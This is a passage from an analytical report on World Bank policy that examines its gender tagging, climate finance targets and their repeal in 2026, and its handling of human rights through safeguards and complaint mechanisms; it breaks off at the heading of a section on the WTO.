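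The share of World Bank projects that measured only how many women they reached fell from 26% before the strategy to 4% afterwards. But most gender indicators still have a baseline of zero. A count of women attending a meeting, for example, always starts from zero, and it cannot show that a gap between women and men has narrowed, because nobody measured the gap beforehand.

Almost nobody can say what the Bank's gender tag has done for women. The Bank has no system for classifying and adding up results on gender, and staff do not agree on what a result is. Some mean less inequality in the country, and others mean more projects with the tag. When the evaluators began, only 92 gender-relevant projects approved since the strategy had a completion report. Some results also go unrecorded. In Peru, women who used Bank-supported legal aid centres told the evaluators that they knew their rights better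 and felt more protected. The project's indicators track little beyond how many people use the centres and whether the women are satisfied.

The clearest changes outside the Bank came through its budget-support loans, which it pays out after a government has carried out agreed reforms. Gender-relevant loans rose from 5% of this lending before the strategy to 40% in fiscal 2022. One loan to Egypt supported two ministerial decrees that ended rules barring women from certain kinds of work and from night work. The evaluators attribute such reforms mainly to committed specialists, supportive managers and good data on the country. Whether women then benefit is less certain. Where the Bank tried to measure how these reforms affected people, about half of the indicators reached their targets.

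### Whether breadth has to come first

The Bank's managers accepted the evaluation's three recommendations, which concerned country-level planning, measuring results, and the roles of gender staff, but they objected to how the evaluators had interpreted their data. In their response, which the Independent Evaluation Group published with the evaluation, they say that the focus on the lowest and highest scores misses how much the whole portfolio changed. Projects with medium to high scores had become four to five times as common. The managers also doubted that the score measures gender relevance properly.

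The criticism that the Bank achieved breadth without depth is too harsh about the middle of the scale, where published figures show that the share of projects scoring from 30 to 55 rose from about 11% to about 36%. But doubts about the score weaken the managers' case. The score depends partly on the wording of project documents, and staff who want the tag learn which words to use. If the score is misleading, it most likely exaggerates the progress that managers are proud of.

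Defenders of the tag also argue that the Bank must address gender in many projects before it can do so in depth. A road engineer who has never thought about women passengers will not design an ambitious project for them, and the tag at least makes the engineer consider them. The evaluators agree that more gender-relevant projects are necessary for progress but not sufficient. In the survey, 57% of World Bank staff found the tag useful or very useful, and even its critics inside the Bank said it had raised awareness.

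The record moderately supports this argument. Broad coverage brought more projects of middling ambition but few of the most ambitious kind, even after six years with the tag, and the advisory service reached that top level without covering everything first. Projects that try to change the norms behind inequality tend to be recent, so the Bank may need more time. But raising awareness would be an odd reason to keep pushing for 100% coverage, since a team that has earned the tag several times is presumably already aware.

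### Growth and rights

Outside critics go further and object to the reason the Bank gives for caring about gender. If women's equality matters because it raises output, that gives the Bank no reason to protect women when a growth policy harms them. Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank's approach to gender mainstreaming* (2022) argues that the Bank often ignores how the economic reforms it asks for affect women, including through lost access to services and more unpaid care work, and so undermines its own goals. The article refers to case studies of Ecuador, Kenya, Ethiopia, Jamaica and Gabon.

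The tag cannot settle this because staff use it to record intended benefits and have no matching label for harm. Budget-support loans are the difficult case because the Bank can use the same loan to help a government legalise night work for women and to press it for the kind of reforms the critics describe.

The evaluation somewhat supports the view that growth arguments shape the Bank's choices. Almost 60% of the Bank's country strategies prioritise labour market inequality, far more than prioritise any other gender issue. But the priorities also fit each country's statistics quite well. Strategies that mention violence against women are mostly for countries with more of it, and work on violence increased over the period. So the growth argument has probably shifted the agenda towards jobs without excluding other issues. Critics who say that it displaced rights also need to explain what the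 Bank would have done otherwise, since its officials might have ignored a demand based on rights alone.

The Bank has since adopted some of the critics' language. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank fails to incorporate key elements of new Gender Strategy* (2024) welcomes new wording on human rights and public services in the 2024–30 strategy, but finds little money or accountability behind it and says the growth argument remains. *Streamlining Versus Substance* (Borrowman and Harris, 2024) argues that negotiators simplifying the rules of the Bank's fund for the poorest countries were about to retreat from the fund's earlier commitments on gender.

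### The strategy and the tag since 2024

The World Bank (2024) built the new strategy around three aims: ending gender-based violence while improving health and education, widening economic opportunities, and engaging women as leaders. In October 2024 it also replaced its Scorecard, the public report on its results. The old Scorecard gave the percentage of projects with the gender tag, and the new one gives the number of people who benefit from actions to advance gender equality.

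In *Does the World Bank's new Corporate Scorecard raise the bar on transparency*, the Bank Information Center, an American group that monitors the Bank, finds the new Scorecard better overall because it reports on individual projects and explains its methods, but finds gaps in the gender indicator. The Independent Evaluation Group had already pointed out that staff decide at the design stage which projects count, as they do with the tag, and that the indicator counts everyone a project reaches as benefiting from it.

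According to the Center for Global Development's *Is the World Bank on the Fast Track to Gender Equality?*, the total stood at 324.3 million people in November 2026, out of 437.8 million expected by 2030. For economic opportunities, it was 128.6 million out of 264.2 million. Reaching three-quarters of a target with four years left may mean that the Bank is working fast or that the target was easy, and a head count does not show which. The center, a research institute in Washington, says outsiders have struggled to find out what the Bank is doing beyond these headline numbers. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank Scorecard midterm review* (2026) similarly criticizes the Scorecard as a whole, saying that it has more data but that much of it is hard to interpret.

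Some work has moved to the country level, as the evaluators wanted. In 2025 teams in 16 countries, including Morocco, Nigeria, India and Peru, began a fast-track programme to coordinate lending, policy advice and private investment around a few gender goals. *A Historic Momentum for Gender Equality at the World Bank Group* (Brixi and Hentschel, 2026) reports swift take-up and meaningful progress towards the targets in the first year. However, Brixi, a former global director for gender at the Bank, has a stake in the strategy, and the paper gives no figures for results.

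The strategy also survived a change of government in Washington, at least formally. In 2025 the new US administration wanted the Bank to return to its core work, a demand that affected climate most. The ministers who oversee the Bank still backed the gender strategy and its implementation plan in their April statement, which the Center for Global Development took as a sign that the United States was isolated. The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2025 wrap-up* (2025), however, accuses the leaders of the Bank and the International Monetary Fund of censoring themselves on gender. A host body can keep a target and stop talking about it, so both accounts can be true.

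The Independent Evaluation Group had recommended a way to separate projects that merely meet the minimum from those that aim to change the causes of inequality. In 2024 the Bank's managers promised a "refresh" of the tag and the flag to encourage more ambitious projects, and board members asked how this would work. Brixi and Hentschel do not mention the tag in their account of the first year, and it is unclear whether the Bank has tightened the standard.

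## Climate targets at the World Bank

The World Bank also set climate targets, but it counted money instead of projects. Unlike the gender tag, which covers a whole project, the climate target counted only the part of a loan that served the climate. The Bank beat its last climate target in the year to June 2025. A year later it dropped the target under pressure from its largest shareholder, the United States.

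### From 28% to 45%

Before the Paris climate conference of 2015, the Bank promised to devote 28% of its financing to climate by 2020. In December 2020 its president, David Malpass, announced a new target, an average of 35% over the following five years, which the Bank included in its 2021 Climate Change Action Plan. *Climate Finance Unchecked* (Donaldson, Farr and Morrissey 2024), an audit for the charity Oxfam, points out that the Bank had already reported 32% in 2018, so the new target was only slightly higher.

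Malpass's successor, Ajay Banga, raised the target to 45% at the 2023 UN climate summit, to take effect in the fiscal year ending in June 2025. He also promised that half of the public-sector money would go to cutting emissions (mitigation) and half to coping with a warmer climate (adaptation). Banga later described the even split as "just random numbers I pulled out", chosen so that poorer countries would not feel ignored.

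Two arms of the World Bank Group lend to governments. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) serves mainly middle-income countries, and the International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest. Their combined climate finance rose from $21.2 billion in fiscal 2021 to $39.2 billion in fiscal 2025, or from 32% to 49% of their lending, according to the World Bank (2025). Including the two arms that deal with private firms, the Group's total for 2025 was $50.8 billion, or 48%.

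Over the same years, lending to governments that did not count as climate finance fell from $45.4 billion to $41.6 billion. Climate finance therefore accounts for all of the reported growth in lending to governments. Either the Bank changed what it lent for, or its staff classified more of the same kinds of loans as climate finance.

### What counts in a road loan

The Bank calls its climate finance "climate co-benefits", meaning the share of a development project's money that supports climate action. It calculates this share with a method that ten development banks created together, which the World Bank's *What You Need to Know About Climate Co-Benefits* (2021) explains. For mitigation, staff consult a list of eligible activities, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Adaptation depends on the place, so staff check the project's design for how climate change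 will affect the project, whether the project intends to deal with that, and which measures will do so.

Suppose the Bank lends $50 million for a road. The government will spend $40 million on the road surface, $8 million on larger drains because engineers expect heavier rain, and $2 million on signs and crossings. The whole road may now survive a flood, but only the cost of the drains counts as climate finance, so the Bank counts $8 million, or 16% of the loan. If the Bank's only other loan that year were $50 million for a solar farm, all of which counts, climate finance would make up 58% of its lending.

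The climate share of real loans varies as widely. In 2025 the Bank counted $27.8 million of a $56 million road project in Laos (49.6%) as climate finance, all of it for adaptation. It counted 10.5% of an additional loan for an expressway in Ethiopia and none of a $4.8 billion operation to support public spending in Ukraine, according to its project list.

A manager who needs a higher share of climate finance can persuade the government to build more drains, or lend for solar power instead of roads. She can also find drains in the existing design that the engineers would have built anyway and document the climate reasons for them. All three raise the Bank's figure, but only the first two change what it finances. The method counts measures that address a climate risk, whether or not they would have happened without the target.

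Staff have also taken shortcuts. In 2022 the Bank Information Center won an appeal for the release of 51 internal documents on the method, and it describes them in *What do the 51 climate finance documents released by the World Bank*. In one part of a farming project in Sri Lanka, staff counted 50% of the money as adaptation finance because two of the four areas of work concerned adaptation. They did not check how much went to each area. With the same shortcut, the imaginary road would score 33%, twice the correct figure, because drains are one of its three items.

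### The audits and the Bank's reply

In its first audit of the Bank's climate finance, in 2022, Oxfam could not verify about 40% of the amount reported for fiscal 2020, or $7 billion, from the information the Bank published. Its second audit, in October 2024, looked at projects after approval. The Bank calculated climate finance when its board approved a project and did not check the figure again, although budgets often change while a project is under way.

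Donaldson and colleagues compared budgets with actual spending in a sample of completed projects and found an average difference of 26–43%, in one direction or the other. Assuming that the climate parts of a project were as likely to change as the rest, they estimated a difference of $24 billion to $41 billion for all the climate finance reported from 2017 to 2023.

Many people took this to mean that billions of dollars were missing. Oxfam (2024) said it had found no sign of mismanaged money and that the Bank had followed the agreed method, which requires reporting only at approval. Oxfam America later changed the headline of its press release from "unaccounted for" to "not being properly tracked". The estimate adds up increases and cuts alike, and Oxfam found no systematic tendency to spend too much or too little, so it doesn't show that the Bank exaggerated its climate finance. The total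 could be about right even if many individual figures are wrong.

The World Bank's *Statement on Climate Finance Accounting* (2024) called Oxfam's analysis inaccurate. The Bank said that it applies a strict method shared by all the multilateral development banks, accounts for every dollar in its budgets and pays out over 95% of the funds it allocates. This is good evidence that money is not missing, but Oxfam did not claim that it was. It does not show what the money was spent on, because a government can spend every dollar of a road loan and still move some of it from drains to asphalt.

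In the same statement the Bank said it was considering better reporting. It now publishes how much climate finance it counts in each part of projects approved from April 2025, and it recalculates the figure at the end of projects that close from July 2025. Oxfam America's *Great Expectations* credits these changes partly to Oxfam's campaign and says they make the Bank a leader in transparency among climate lenders. The Group's private-sector arms still publish only totals. *Grading the World Bank Group on climate justice principles*, a Bretton Woods Project briefing by Sward and Le Lannou (2026), says outsiders therefore could not verify almost a quarter of the Group's climate finance in 2025.

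Núñez-Mujica, Ramachandran and Morris reviewed 2,554 projects from 2000 to 2022 for *What Counts as Climate?* and found hundreds with a climate label that seemed barely related to mitigation or adaptation, including teacher training in Guyana and automated payments to civil servants in Afghanistan. When the Center for Global Development repeated the exercise for fiscal 2023 and 2024, 825 of the 925 projects that listed their themes listed climate change as one.

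The Bank replies that climate is not the main reason for such projects, and that it sometimes counts less than 10% of their funding as climate finance. This is a reasonable defence of the total, since counting 5% of a school's funding adds very little to it. It is a weaker defence of the figures for individual projects, because many project documents never explained the connection to climate. Kenny (2025), in *Do Climate Targets Affect Lending at the World Bank?*, mentions a rural road project in Ethiopia for which the Bank counted $25 million as mitigation, although it expected the project to increase emissions.

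### Whether the target changed the lending

Bank staff who worked on co-benefits said in 2021 that the target had made them try harder to consider climate in every field. The share of projects for governments that include some climate finance supports their claim, having risen from 37% at the start of the first action plan to 97% in 2025. But this figure doesn't show whether projects added new climate measures, such as drains, or labelled ones they would have included anyway.

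Kenny, an economist at the Center for Global Development, looked for signs that the Bank was lending differently. Agriculture, energy, transport and water, where one would expect climate money to go, received 43% of the Bank's lending in fiscal 2015 and 37% in 2024. The decline is weaker evidence against the target than it looks, because the share had fallen to 28% in 2020, as lending for health and social protection grew, and then recovered. Even so, it never returned to its 2015 level, while reported climate finance kept setting records.

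Most of the growth in climate finance came from projects in which less than half of the money counted toward it. Kenny, citing Kaya and Leblebicioglu, notes that the share of projects with any adaptation finance rose from 7% to 86% between 2010 and 2021, while the number devoted mainly to climate did not increase. The World Bank's gender projects followed a similar pattern, with broad growth but few additions among those most focused on gender. The climate figures end before Banga raised the target to 45%, so they are weak evidence about the target's final years.

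Kenny also read the economic case for 50 projects. The Bank estimates each project's rate of return, sometimes including a notional price on the emissions the project would cause or avoid. That price did not decide whether any of the 50 projects as a whole reached the minimum return. It made a difference only to parts of a few projects, such as reinforcing the power grid in Eswatini, which had a negative return until the Bank included the emissions saved. Kenny did not choose the 50 at random, and the Bank may have dropped high-emission projects before they reached this stage. He concludes that the target had some effect on lending but probably not a large one.

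This is roughly what Gehring and Oberthür's work on institutions would predict. The Bank financed climate measures where they were also good development, and it rarely had to give up anything to meet the target. Possible exceptions are a sea wall in the Marshall Islands, which has an expected return below 2%, and a green urban development project in China, which Kenny doubts would have been a priority without its effect on emissions.

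About a quarter of the climate finance for governments in 2025 went through budget-support loans. Sward and Le Lannou object that a government can spend such a loan on anything, and that the Bank has no robust way to tell whether the reforms it asks for in return help the climate. They also object that only 9% of the Group's climate finance came as grants, so most of it adds to the debts of countries that did little to cause climate change.

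When Oxfam published its second audit, the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group had never evaluated the climate finance portfolio, though it had evaluated the Bank's work on gender. The Bank raised the climate target twice without an independent account of what the earlier targets had achieved.

### How the United States got the target removed

The action plan was due to expire on 30 June 2026. In April the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called for "jettisoning" the 45% target, according to Argus Media's *World Bank to drop climate finance targets* (2026). He said the target "breeds inefficiency, distorts economic decision making" and distracts the Bank from its core mission. He wanted the Bank to finance more gas projects and let borrowers choose their sources of energy, including coal.

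A country's voting power at the Bank depends mainly on how many shares it holds. The United States has around 16% of the votes in the IBRD, more than any other member. The next largest shareholders are Japan, China, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The United States can block changes to the IBRD's founding articles, which need 85% of the votes, but it has far too few votes to decide an ordinary vote on a lending target on its own.

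Most of the other members wanted to keep a climate commitment. The website Carbon Brief reports that in 2025, 19 of the Bank's 25 executive directors, who represent its 189 member governments, signed a statement supporting both a climate plan and a target (Gabbatiss, 2026). The United States, Russia, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia refused, and Japan and India abstained. A group representing nearly 100 developing countries, led by Brazil and China, then wrote that countries were pursuing climate action along paths they had chosen themselves. This undercut Bessent's description of climate action as an "elite belief".

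On 29 June the Bank announced that it would retire both the 45% target and the older 35% one and extend the rest of the plan. The directors had negotiated in private, so any explanation of why the majority gave way is partly inference. The plan's expiry date helped the objectors, because the majority needed a new agreement to keep any of it. The British development minister, Jenny Chapman, called the result a compromise and said it had not been clear that the plan would survive. Clemence Landers of the Center for Global Development, interviewed for *World Bank drops climate finance target amid US pressure* (Schonhardt, 2026), thought the Bank was doing its best "to not rankle its largest shareholder".

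In their letter, the developing countries had insisted that the Bank "must remain firmly client-driven", and the Bank's announcement also described its climate work as "firmly client driven". The countries meant that the Bank should finance the climate projects they asked for. The Bank could use the same principle to justify having no numerical target, because its clients would decide how much to borrow for climate.

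### What survived

The United States had sought much wider cuts to the Bank's climate work than it got, according to *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) by NRDC, an American environmental group. The other members secured an indefinite extension of the action plan. The Bank will still check that new projects are consistent with the Paris Agreement and report its co-benefits. It also kept two climate indicators on its Scorecard, net greenhouse gas emissions and the number of people better protected against climate risks. The Independent Evaluation Group will evaluate the plan at the board's request.

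Three narrower targets also remain: 45% for IDA until 2028, 30% for the IBRD until 2030 and 35% for the International Finance Corporation until 2030. Members had agreed to the IDA and IBRD targets as part of deals to give those arms more money, so dropping them would have meant reopening the deals. Banga had announced the Group-wide 45% target at a summit, so it could be dropped without reopening a deal.

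The IBRD's climate share reached 55% in 2025, so it could fall by almost half and still meet the 30% target. IDA's share was only 42% that year and must rise to meet its target.

### Spending or results

The Bank presented the repeal as completing a shift "from inputs to outcomes", meaning from how much it spends to what the spending achieves. There is a good argument for such a shift. Kenny calculates that ten projects account for about half of the yearly emission cuts the Bank expects from its portfolio. They cost $2.1 billion, about a tenth of the mitigation finance the Bank reported for 2024 alone. A spending target gives staff no more credit for one of those ten than for any other project of the same size. Ritchie found in *World Bank Climate Mitigation* that the Bank's mitigation projects rarely track emissions as a measure of success.

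In *The significance of the World Bank's climate retreat*, Thomas (2026), who once led the Independent Evaluation Group, regards the change as a reversal of priorities. He grants that "creative accounting" can defeat a spending target, but argues that results still depend on money and that governments can see from a numerical target what they can come to the Bank for. This matters most for mitigation, because much of the benefit of a country's emission cuts goes to other countries, so its government has less reason to borrow for them.

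The Bank's explanation would be more convincing if the Bank had replaced the target with a goal for results. Its announcement promised only to keep tracking the two indicators, which were already on the Scorecard while the target was in force. The indicators also have some of the old figure's weaknesses. The Bank's 2026 figures for them, 465 million people and 345 million tons of emissions a year, are only what it expects from current projects. Dropping the target was a retreat from a commitment, even if the lending turns out not to change.

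It is too early to tell whether the repeal will reduce the Bank's climate finance. In fiscal 2026, which ended the day after the announcement, the Group's own climate finance fell to $48 billion, or 44% of its financing, according to the World Bank's *Climate Change*. The repeal came too late to cause that fall, though months of American pressure may have contributed. The Bank emphasises that it also attracted a record $48 billion of private money for climate. Landers expects it to keep financing renewable energy where countries want it, but Gaia Larsen of the World Resources Institute would not be surprised to see climate investment fall.

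### Targets, safeguards and treaty duties

A target applies to everything a bank does and leaves staff to decide where to act. It gives the manager of a health or education project, who might never have considered climate, a reason to look for a useful measure. It can't stop a harmful project, because a 45% climate finance target doesn't restrict the other 55% of financing. The Bank has separate safeguards for that. Its Paris check requires a project to use lower-carbon options where technically and economically feasible, and to avoid committing a country to high emissions for decades. Such a rule can change a bad project, but it gives staff no reason to improve a project that already passes.

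The Paris Agreement requires developed countries, but not the Bank, to provide climate finance to developing ones, and in 2024 governments set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. No treaty fixes the Bank's contribution, so the 45% target gave governments a rough idea of how much they could expect from the largest single source. According to Gabbatiss, about a fifth of the climate finance that developed countries provide or attract comes from their share of the Bank's lending. European governments therefore had their own interest in the target, apart from any concern for the Bank's borrowers.

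A target is also quicker to adopt than a treaty and easier to remove. Banga could announce the 45% target without any parliament having to ratify it, and it lasted two and a half years. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, it ended only its own duty to provide finance, and the other parties remained bound. It stayed in the World Bank, however, and got the target removed for every member.

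## Human rights at the World Bank

The World Bank has set targets for gender and climate but never for human rights, and its staff have no label for projects that serve human rights. The Bank took up gender and climate once managers could present them as good economics. Human rights first faced a legal barrier, because the Bank's lawyers long read a clause in its founding text as excluding them. Human rights concerns did gain an indirect route through the Inspection Panel's complaints procedure, which holds the Bank to its own rules. Some of those rules protect the same interests as human rights treaties.

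### The ban on political considerations

The IBRD's 1944 Articles of Agreement state that the Bank "shall not interfere in the political affairs of any member" and that only economic considerations may guide its decisions. In the mid-1960s the UN General Assembly asked the Bank to stop helping South Africa, because of apartheid, and Portugal, because of its colonies. The Bank refused in 1967, citing a legal opinion that such a step would be political.

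The executive directors can interpret the Articles by a simple majority, but in practice they have relied on the general counsel, the Bank's chief lawyer. Philip Alston, then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, traced how the lawyers' views changed in a report to the General Assembly (Alston (2015), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*). In 1995 the general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, thought the Bank already promoted economic, social and cultural rights, such as the right to education, but that the Articles would normally stop it from promoting political rights. He allowed an exception where violations were so widespread that they had significant economic effects.

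Roberto Dañino went furthest, in an opinion he circulated in January 2006 on his last day in the job. He argued that the Bank could consider any human right with economic relevance, should do so where violations had an economic impact, and could help governments meet human rights obligations they had already accepted.

Dañino's successors as general counsel retreated from his opinion. Later in 2006 Ana Palacio said it allowed the Bank to act on human rights but did not require it to, and that human rights would not be a reason for more loan conditions. In 2012 Anne-Marie Leroy co-signed a letter telling two UN experts that the Bank was limited to matters with a "direct and obvious economic effect". A few months later she pointed out that the Board had never endorsed Dañino's opinion, so nobody should present it as Bank policy.

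### Alston's attack and the Bank's replies

Alston called the Bank "a human rights-free zone" for most purposes. His best argument is that the Bank is inconsistent. In 2012 Leroy also wrote a legal note allowing the Bank to work on criminal justice. She reasoned that crime deters investment and harms the poor, and that the Bank could manage the risk of straying into politics, for instance by staying out of individual cases. Alston replied that the same reasoning would justify a human rights policy. The Bank's lawyers had also allowed work on corruption, money laundering and terrorist financing, none of which is obviously less political than human rights.

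The Bank's treatment of environmental treaties is even harder to reconcile with its legal position. Its safeguards already required staff to consider a borrower's obligations under those treaties, and this had caused no great controversy. By 2015 every country had also joined several human rights treaties. Gehring and Oberthür consider overlapping membership necessary for commitments to pass from one institution to another. Here the overlap was almost complete, yet the commitments did not pass to the Bank, so shared membership is clearly not enough. Alston urged governments to take the same positions at the Bank as in human rights bodies. Raustiala and Victor found the same kind of mismatch between ministries negotiating over seeds.

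Alston also read the documents of 13 projects on gender-based violence that the Bank approved between 2012 and 2015. None dealt in any depth with human rights. The documents describe the women as clients or service recipients and do not mention the government's own legal obligations or abuse by police and health workers. The Bank did publish good research on rights, some of it paid for by its Nordic Trust Fund, but Alston knew of no significant policy change that resulted. This is roughly what Koskenniemi's critique of human rights mainstreaming would lead one to expect.

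Bank officials usually gave Alston one of two replies. Some warned that a human rights policy would transform the Bank and create political havoc. Others said that the Bank already did so much for human rights, through schools, clinics and clean water, that a policy would change little. Alston treats these replies as contradictory, and they are if both are meant to cover all human rights. But a policy could plausibly change little in the Bank's work on education and health, and still be as disruptive as some officials feared if it covered free elections or a free press.

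The fear of havoc had some basis. Governments and campaigners had repeatedly asked the Bank to punish countries by withholding loans, and it sometimes gave in. Alston himself thought these sanctions arbitrary. If the Bank punished every member accused of serious violations, he wrote, it would have very few borrowers "and just as few lenders". He wanted a narrower approach, in which the Bank would commit to doing no harm through its own projects and adopt a policy stating when it would have to withdraw from one.

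### How a complaint proceeds

The Bank already had a body that checked for harm, the Inspection Panel. In the early 1990s, a dam on India's Narmada River that the Bank had helped to finance caused a scandal because of the damage it did to people and the environment. In 1993 the Board created the panel, whose three members are independent of the Bank's managers. It was the first such body at any international organisation.

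A complaint now goes through these steps.

1. Two or more people in the project's country send a request. The Inspection Panel's *How to File a Complaint* asks them to show that the Bank's breach of its own policies has directly harmed their "rights or interests", or is likely to. They must already have raised the matter with Bank staff.
2. The managers respond. The Panel checks whether the request is admissible and advises the Board on whether to investigate.
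3. The Board approves the investigation or refuses it.
4. If the Board approves, the two sides may try mediation first, through a Dispute Resolution Service. Under the Inspection Panel's *2025 IPN Operating Procedures* (2025), mediation is voluntary and the service reports to the Board separately from the Panel.
5. Otherwise the Panel investigates and reports whether the Bank broke its rules and whether harm followed. It has no power to recommend a remedy.
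6. The managers agree an action plan with the government and submit it to the Board. The Panel can check later that they have carried it out, but only under certain conditions.

In 2014 and 2015 villagers in western Uganda complained about a road upgrade funded by the Bank. They said, among other things, that construction workers had sexually abused girls, some of whom became pregnant. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015, but the Panel still investigated. It reported in 2016 that the Bank had not properly assessed how an influx of workers would affect the villages, or supervised the project well enough. The Panel had to treat the abuse as a failure of assessment and supervision because the Bank had no safeguard on sexual violence. The managers' plan included support for the girls. According to Devex's *World Bank Inspection Panel chair*, this case and one in the Democratic Republic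 of Congo also led to new Bank guidelines on gender-based violence.

*The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints* (Bradlow and Hunter, 2026) counts the Uganda case among the system's successes. Bradlow and Hunter are law professors who were involved in setting up the Panel. The case is a success mainly for later projects, since the girls received help only after the abuse. The Bank also gave up most of its influence over how the road was finished when it cancelled the loan.

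### What complaints have changed

By May 2026 the Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to Bradlow and Hunter. That is about six a year. The Panel's *News & Visuals* gives eight for fiscal 2025. By comparison, the Bank approved about 320 lending projects a year in the years to 2023. Most complaints never lead to an investigation. Devex's *What you need to know about the World Bank's Inspection Panel* reported in about 2015 that the Panel had investigated 34 of 104, partly because it may decline to investigate if managers offer a good enough plan. By 2018 the Panel had received 128 requests and was on its 36th investigation.

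Strict entry rules and low public awareness explain the small number of complaints better than a lack of problems does. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), written by outside experts for the Board, found that the Panel handles fewer cases, relative to the size of the Bank's portfolio, than similar bodies at other development banks, and that its entry rules are stricter. Borrowers do not have to tell people that the Panel exists, and some villagers do not even know that the World Bank is paying for the project. Remedies are also slow. In March 2026 managers were still carrying out the plan for a coastal project in Togo, a case the Panel had registered in September 2021.

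The political scientist Ranjit Lall cites some statistical evidence, including a 2015 article by Mark Buntaine, that complaint bodies lead officials to follow their institution's policies more closely. This change in behavior matters for later lending, but it does not establish that later projects harm fewer people. Staff who fear a complaint may design a dam better, or they may drop it and lend for something less likely to attract attention.

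In *Making Global Governance Accountable*, Lall examined why some institutions adopt such mechanisms, following 52 institutions from 1960 to 2018. Adoption was more likely where more international campaign groups worked on an institution's subject, and about half of this relationship came from groups based in its five most powerful member countries. The link was stronger where governments found the institution's work hard to monitor. Neither the IMF nor the WTO has a complaints procedure. The findings fit the prediction that binding rules need the support of powerful members. They also suggest that these members support complaints mechanisms because their finance ministries can learn from complaints what the Bank's staff are doing in places that ministry officials do not visit.

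### Standards without the treaties

Alston had hoped that the new safeguards the Bank was drafting in 2015 would refer to human rights law. He and 27 other UN experts complained that the first draft seemed to go out of its way to avoid doing so. The Institute for International Law and Justice's *The World Bank Inspection Panel and International Human Rights Law* (2017) records extensive discussion of the subject during the consultation. The Bank adopted its Environmental and Social Framework in August 2016 and began to use it in October 2018. The Framework mentions the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in its opening vision statement but does not make human rights treaties a condition of loans.

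The World Bank sets out borrowers' duties in ten standards, on subjects including labour, resettlement, Indigenous peoples and consultation. A government that moves families to make way for a reservoir must compensate them and help them restore their livelihoods. In some circumstances it needs the consent of Indigenous peoples. These duties come close to rights, and the borrower accepts them in a loan agreement that the Bank can enforce.

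The gap is wider on trade unions. The labour standard supports workers' organisations where national law recognises them. Where the law restricts them, the standard requires only that the project not stop workers from finding another way to raise grievances. The human rights treaties protect the right to form a union without making it depend on national law in this way. The Framework also covers only investment projects, not the Bank's budget-support loans.

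Competition is part of the reason the Bank went no further. China overtook it as a development lender in 2011, and in 2015 governments set up two new development banks whose founding texts copy the World Bank's ban on political considerations. A borrower that dislikes the World Bank's conditions can now more easily go elsewhere, as theories of forum shopping would predict. Alston thought the Bank should compete on the quality of its projects, and noted that its own evaluators had found that the benefits of safeguards exceeded their costs. Bugalski (2016) adds two other reasons, borrowing countries' growing influence on the Board and a backlash against the Panel's critical findings.

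### Uganda's law against homosexuality

In February 2014 the Bank delayed a $90 million health loan to Uganda, which had just adopted a harsh law against homosexuality. Alston thought the decision was well intentioned but poorly justified, because the Bank had no written policy to support it and did not explain why it singled out Uganda when many other borrowers also criminalised homosexuality. He thought the main effect was probably to convince more governments that the Bank should stay away from human rights.

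Uganda passed another such law in 2023, with life imprisonment for same-sex acts and the death penalty in some cases. In August of that year the Bank said the law contradicted its values and stopped presenting new public lending for Uganda to its Board until it had tested extra protections. Existing projects continued. In June 2025, with the law still in force, the Bank judged the protections satisfactory and moved to resume lending, starting with projects for education, social protection and refugees.

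This time the Bank could rely on a directive accompanying the Framework, which requires staff to look for risks to vulnerable groups and lists sexual orientation among the reasons a person may be vulnerable. That answers part of Alston's complaint about the earlier decision. It also explains why lending could restart without a change in the law. The Bank had asked whether its own projects would discriminate, and the people running a project can promise not to. Such promises don't cover what others do, so a neighbour could still report a gay patient to the police even if his clinic had a strict confidentiality policy.

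### Who decides what a safeguard means

The IFC, which lends to private firms, has its own complaints office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman. In 2022 it received a complaint about six Cambodian microfinance lenders in which the IFC had invested. The 18 complainants described losing land and going hungry, and families said children had left school to help repay debts. In October 2025 the office found the IFC had failed to assess the risks to vulnerable borrowers.

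The IFC's managers defended themselves on the facts, but they also argued, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) explains, that the IFC's social standards covered what borrowers did with a loan, while a separate set of principles covered how lenders granted and collected it. In June 2026 the Board sided with the managers and declared that the IFC had broken no policy. It approved a special plan to help the complainants, but suspended the office's other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and barred new ones. In TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), two advocates for affected communities call the decision unprecedented and say that the head of the office resigned because of it. The IFC (2026) confirmed the resignation and praised her work.

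The Board writes the standards, so it has a fair claim to interpret them. But it was also judging its own institution, and its ruling closed the procedure to people whose complaints nobody had yet heard.

The same month, the Board decided to merge this office, the Inspection Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service into one body. The World Bank (2026) promised that current cases would continue and that the merger would ensure "non-regression", meaning no loss of existing protections. Bradlow and Hunter had wanted a three-member panel to keep control of investigations, because three people can resist pressure from managers better than one. The Board chose a single director general and appointed Woochong Um in November. According to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the new body's policy was still unwritten in July.

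### Success or substitute

The case for avoiding the word "rights" is practical, because borrowers who would have rejected a human rights policy accepted duties on resettlement and consultation that came with funding and a panel to hear complaints. An evicted family often gets less than this from human rights treaties that its government ignores. Alston replies that a right belongs to the person who claims it, whereas a standard makes her a beneficiary of someone else's good management. Rights also come with decades of agreed interpretation. These are serious points, but he does not show that the women in his 13 projects fared worse because the documents left the word out.

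Lawyers in the Bank's own legal department disagree about human rights obligations. Siobhán McInerney-Lankford, a senior counsel there, wrote *International Human Rights Law, Normative Hierarchy, and Development Policy* with Fellmeth in a personal capacity. The paper argues that human rights law does not require development agencies to make rights their main concern, but does not let them ignore its binding rules.

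The safeguards have partly succeeded within Bank projects, where they have led to changes and brought some people a remedy, but they are a poor substitute for rights outside those projects. The Task Force measured the complaint bodies against the UN's criteria for grievance procedures but left out the criterion that outcomes should respect human rights. It reasoned that the Bank's policies already deal with rights in various ways. That reasoning holds only for harms the policies cover, as the Board interprets them. The Cambodian borrowers, who had lost land and food, lost their case on the question of which set of rules applied to debt collection.

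## Human rights, gender and environment at the World Trade Organization

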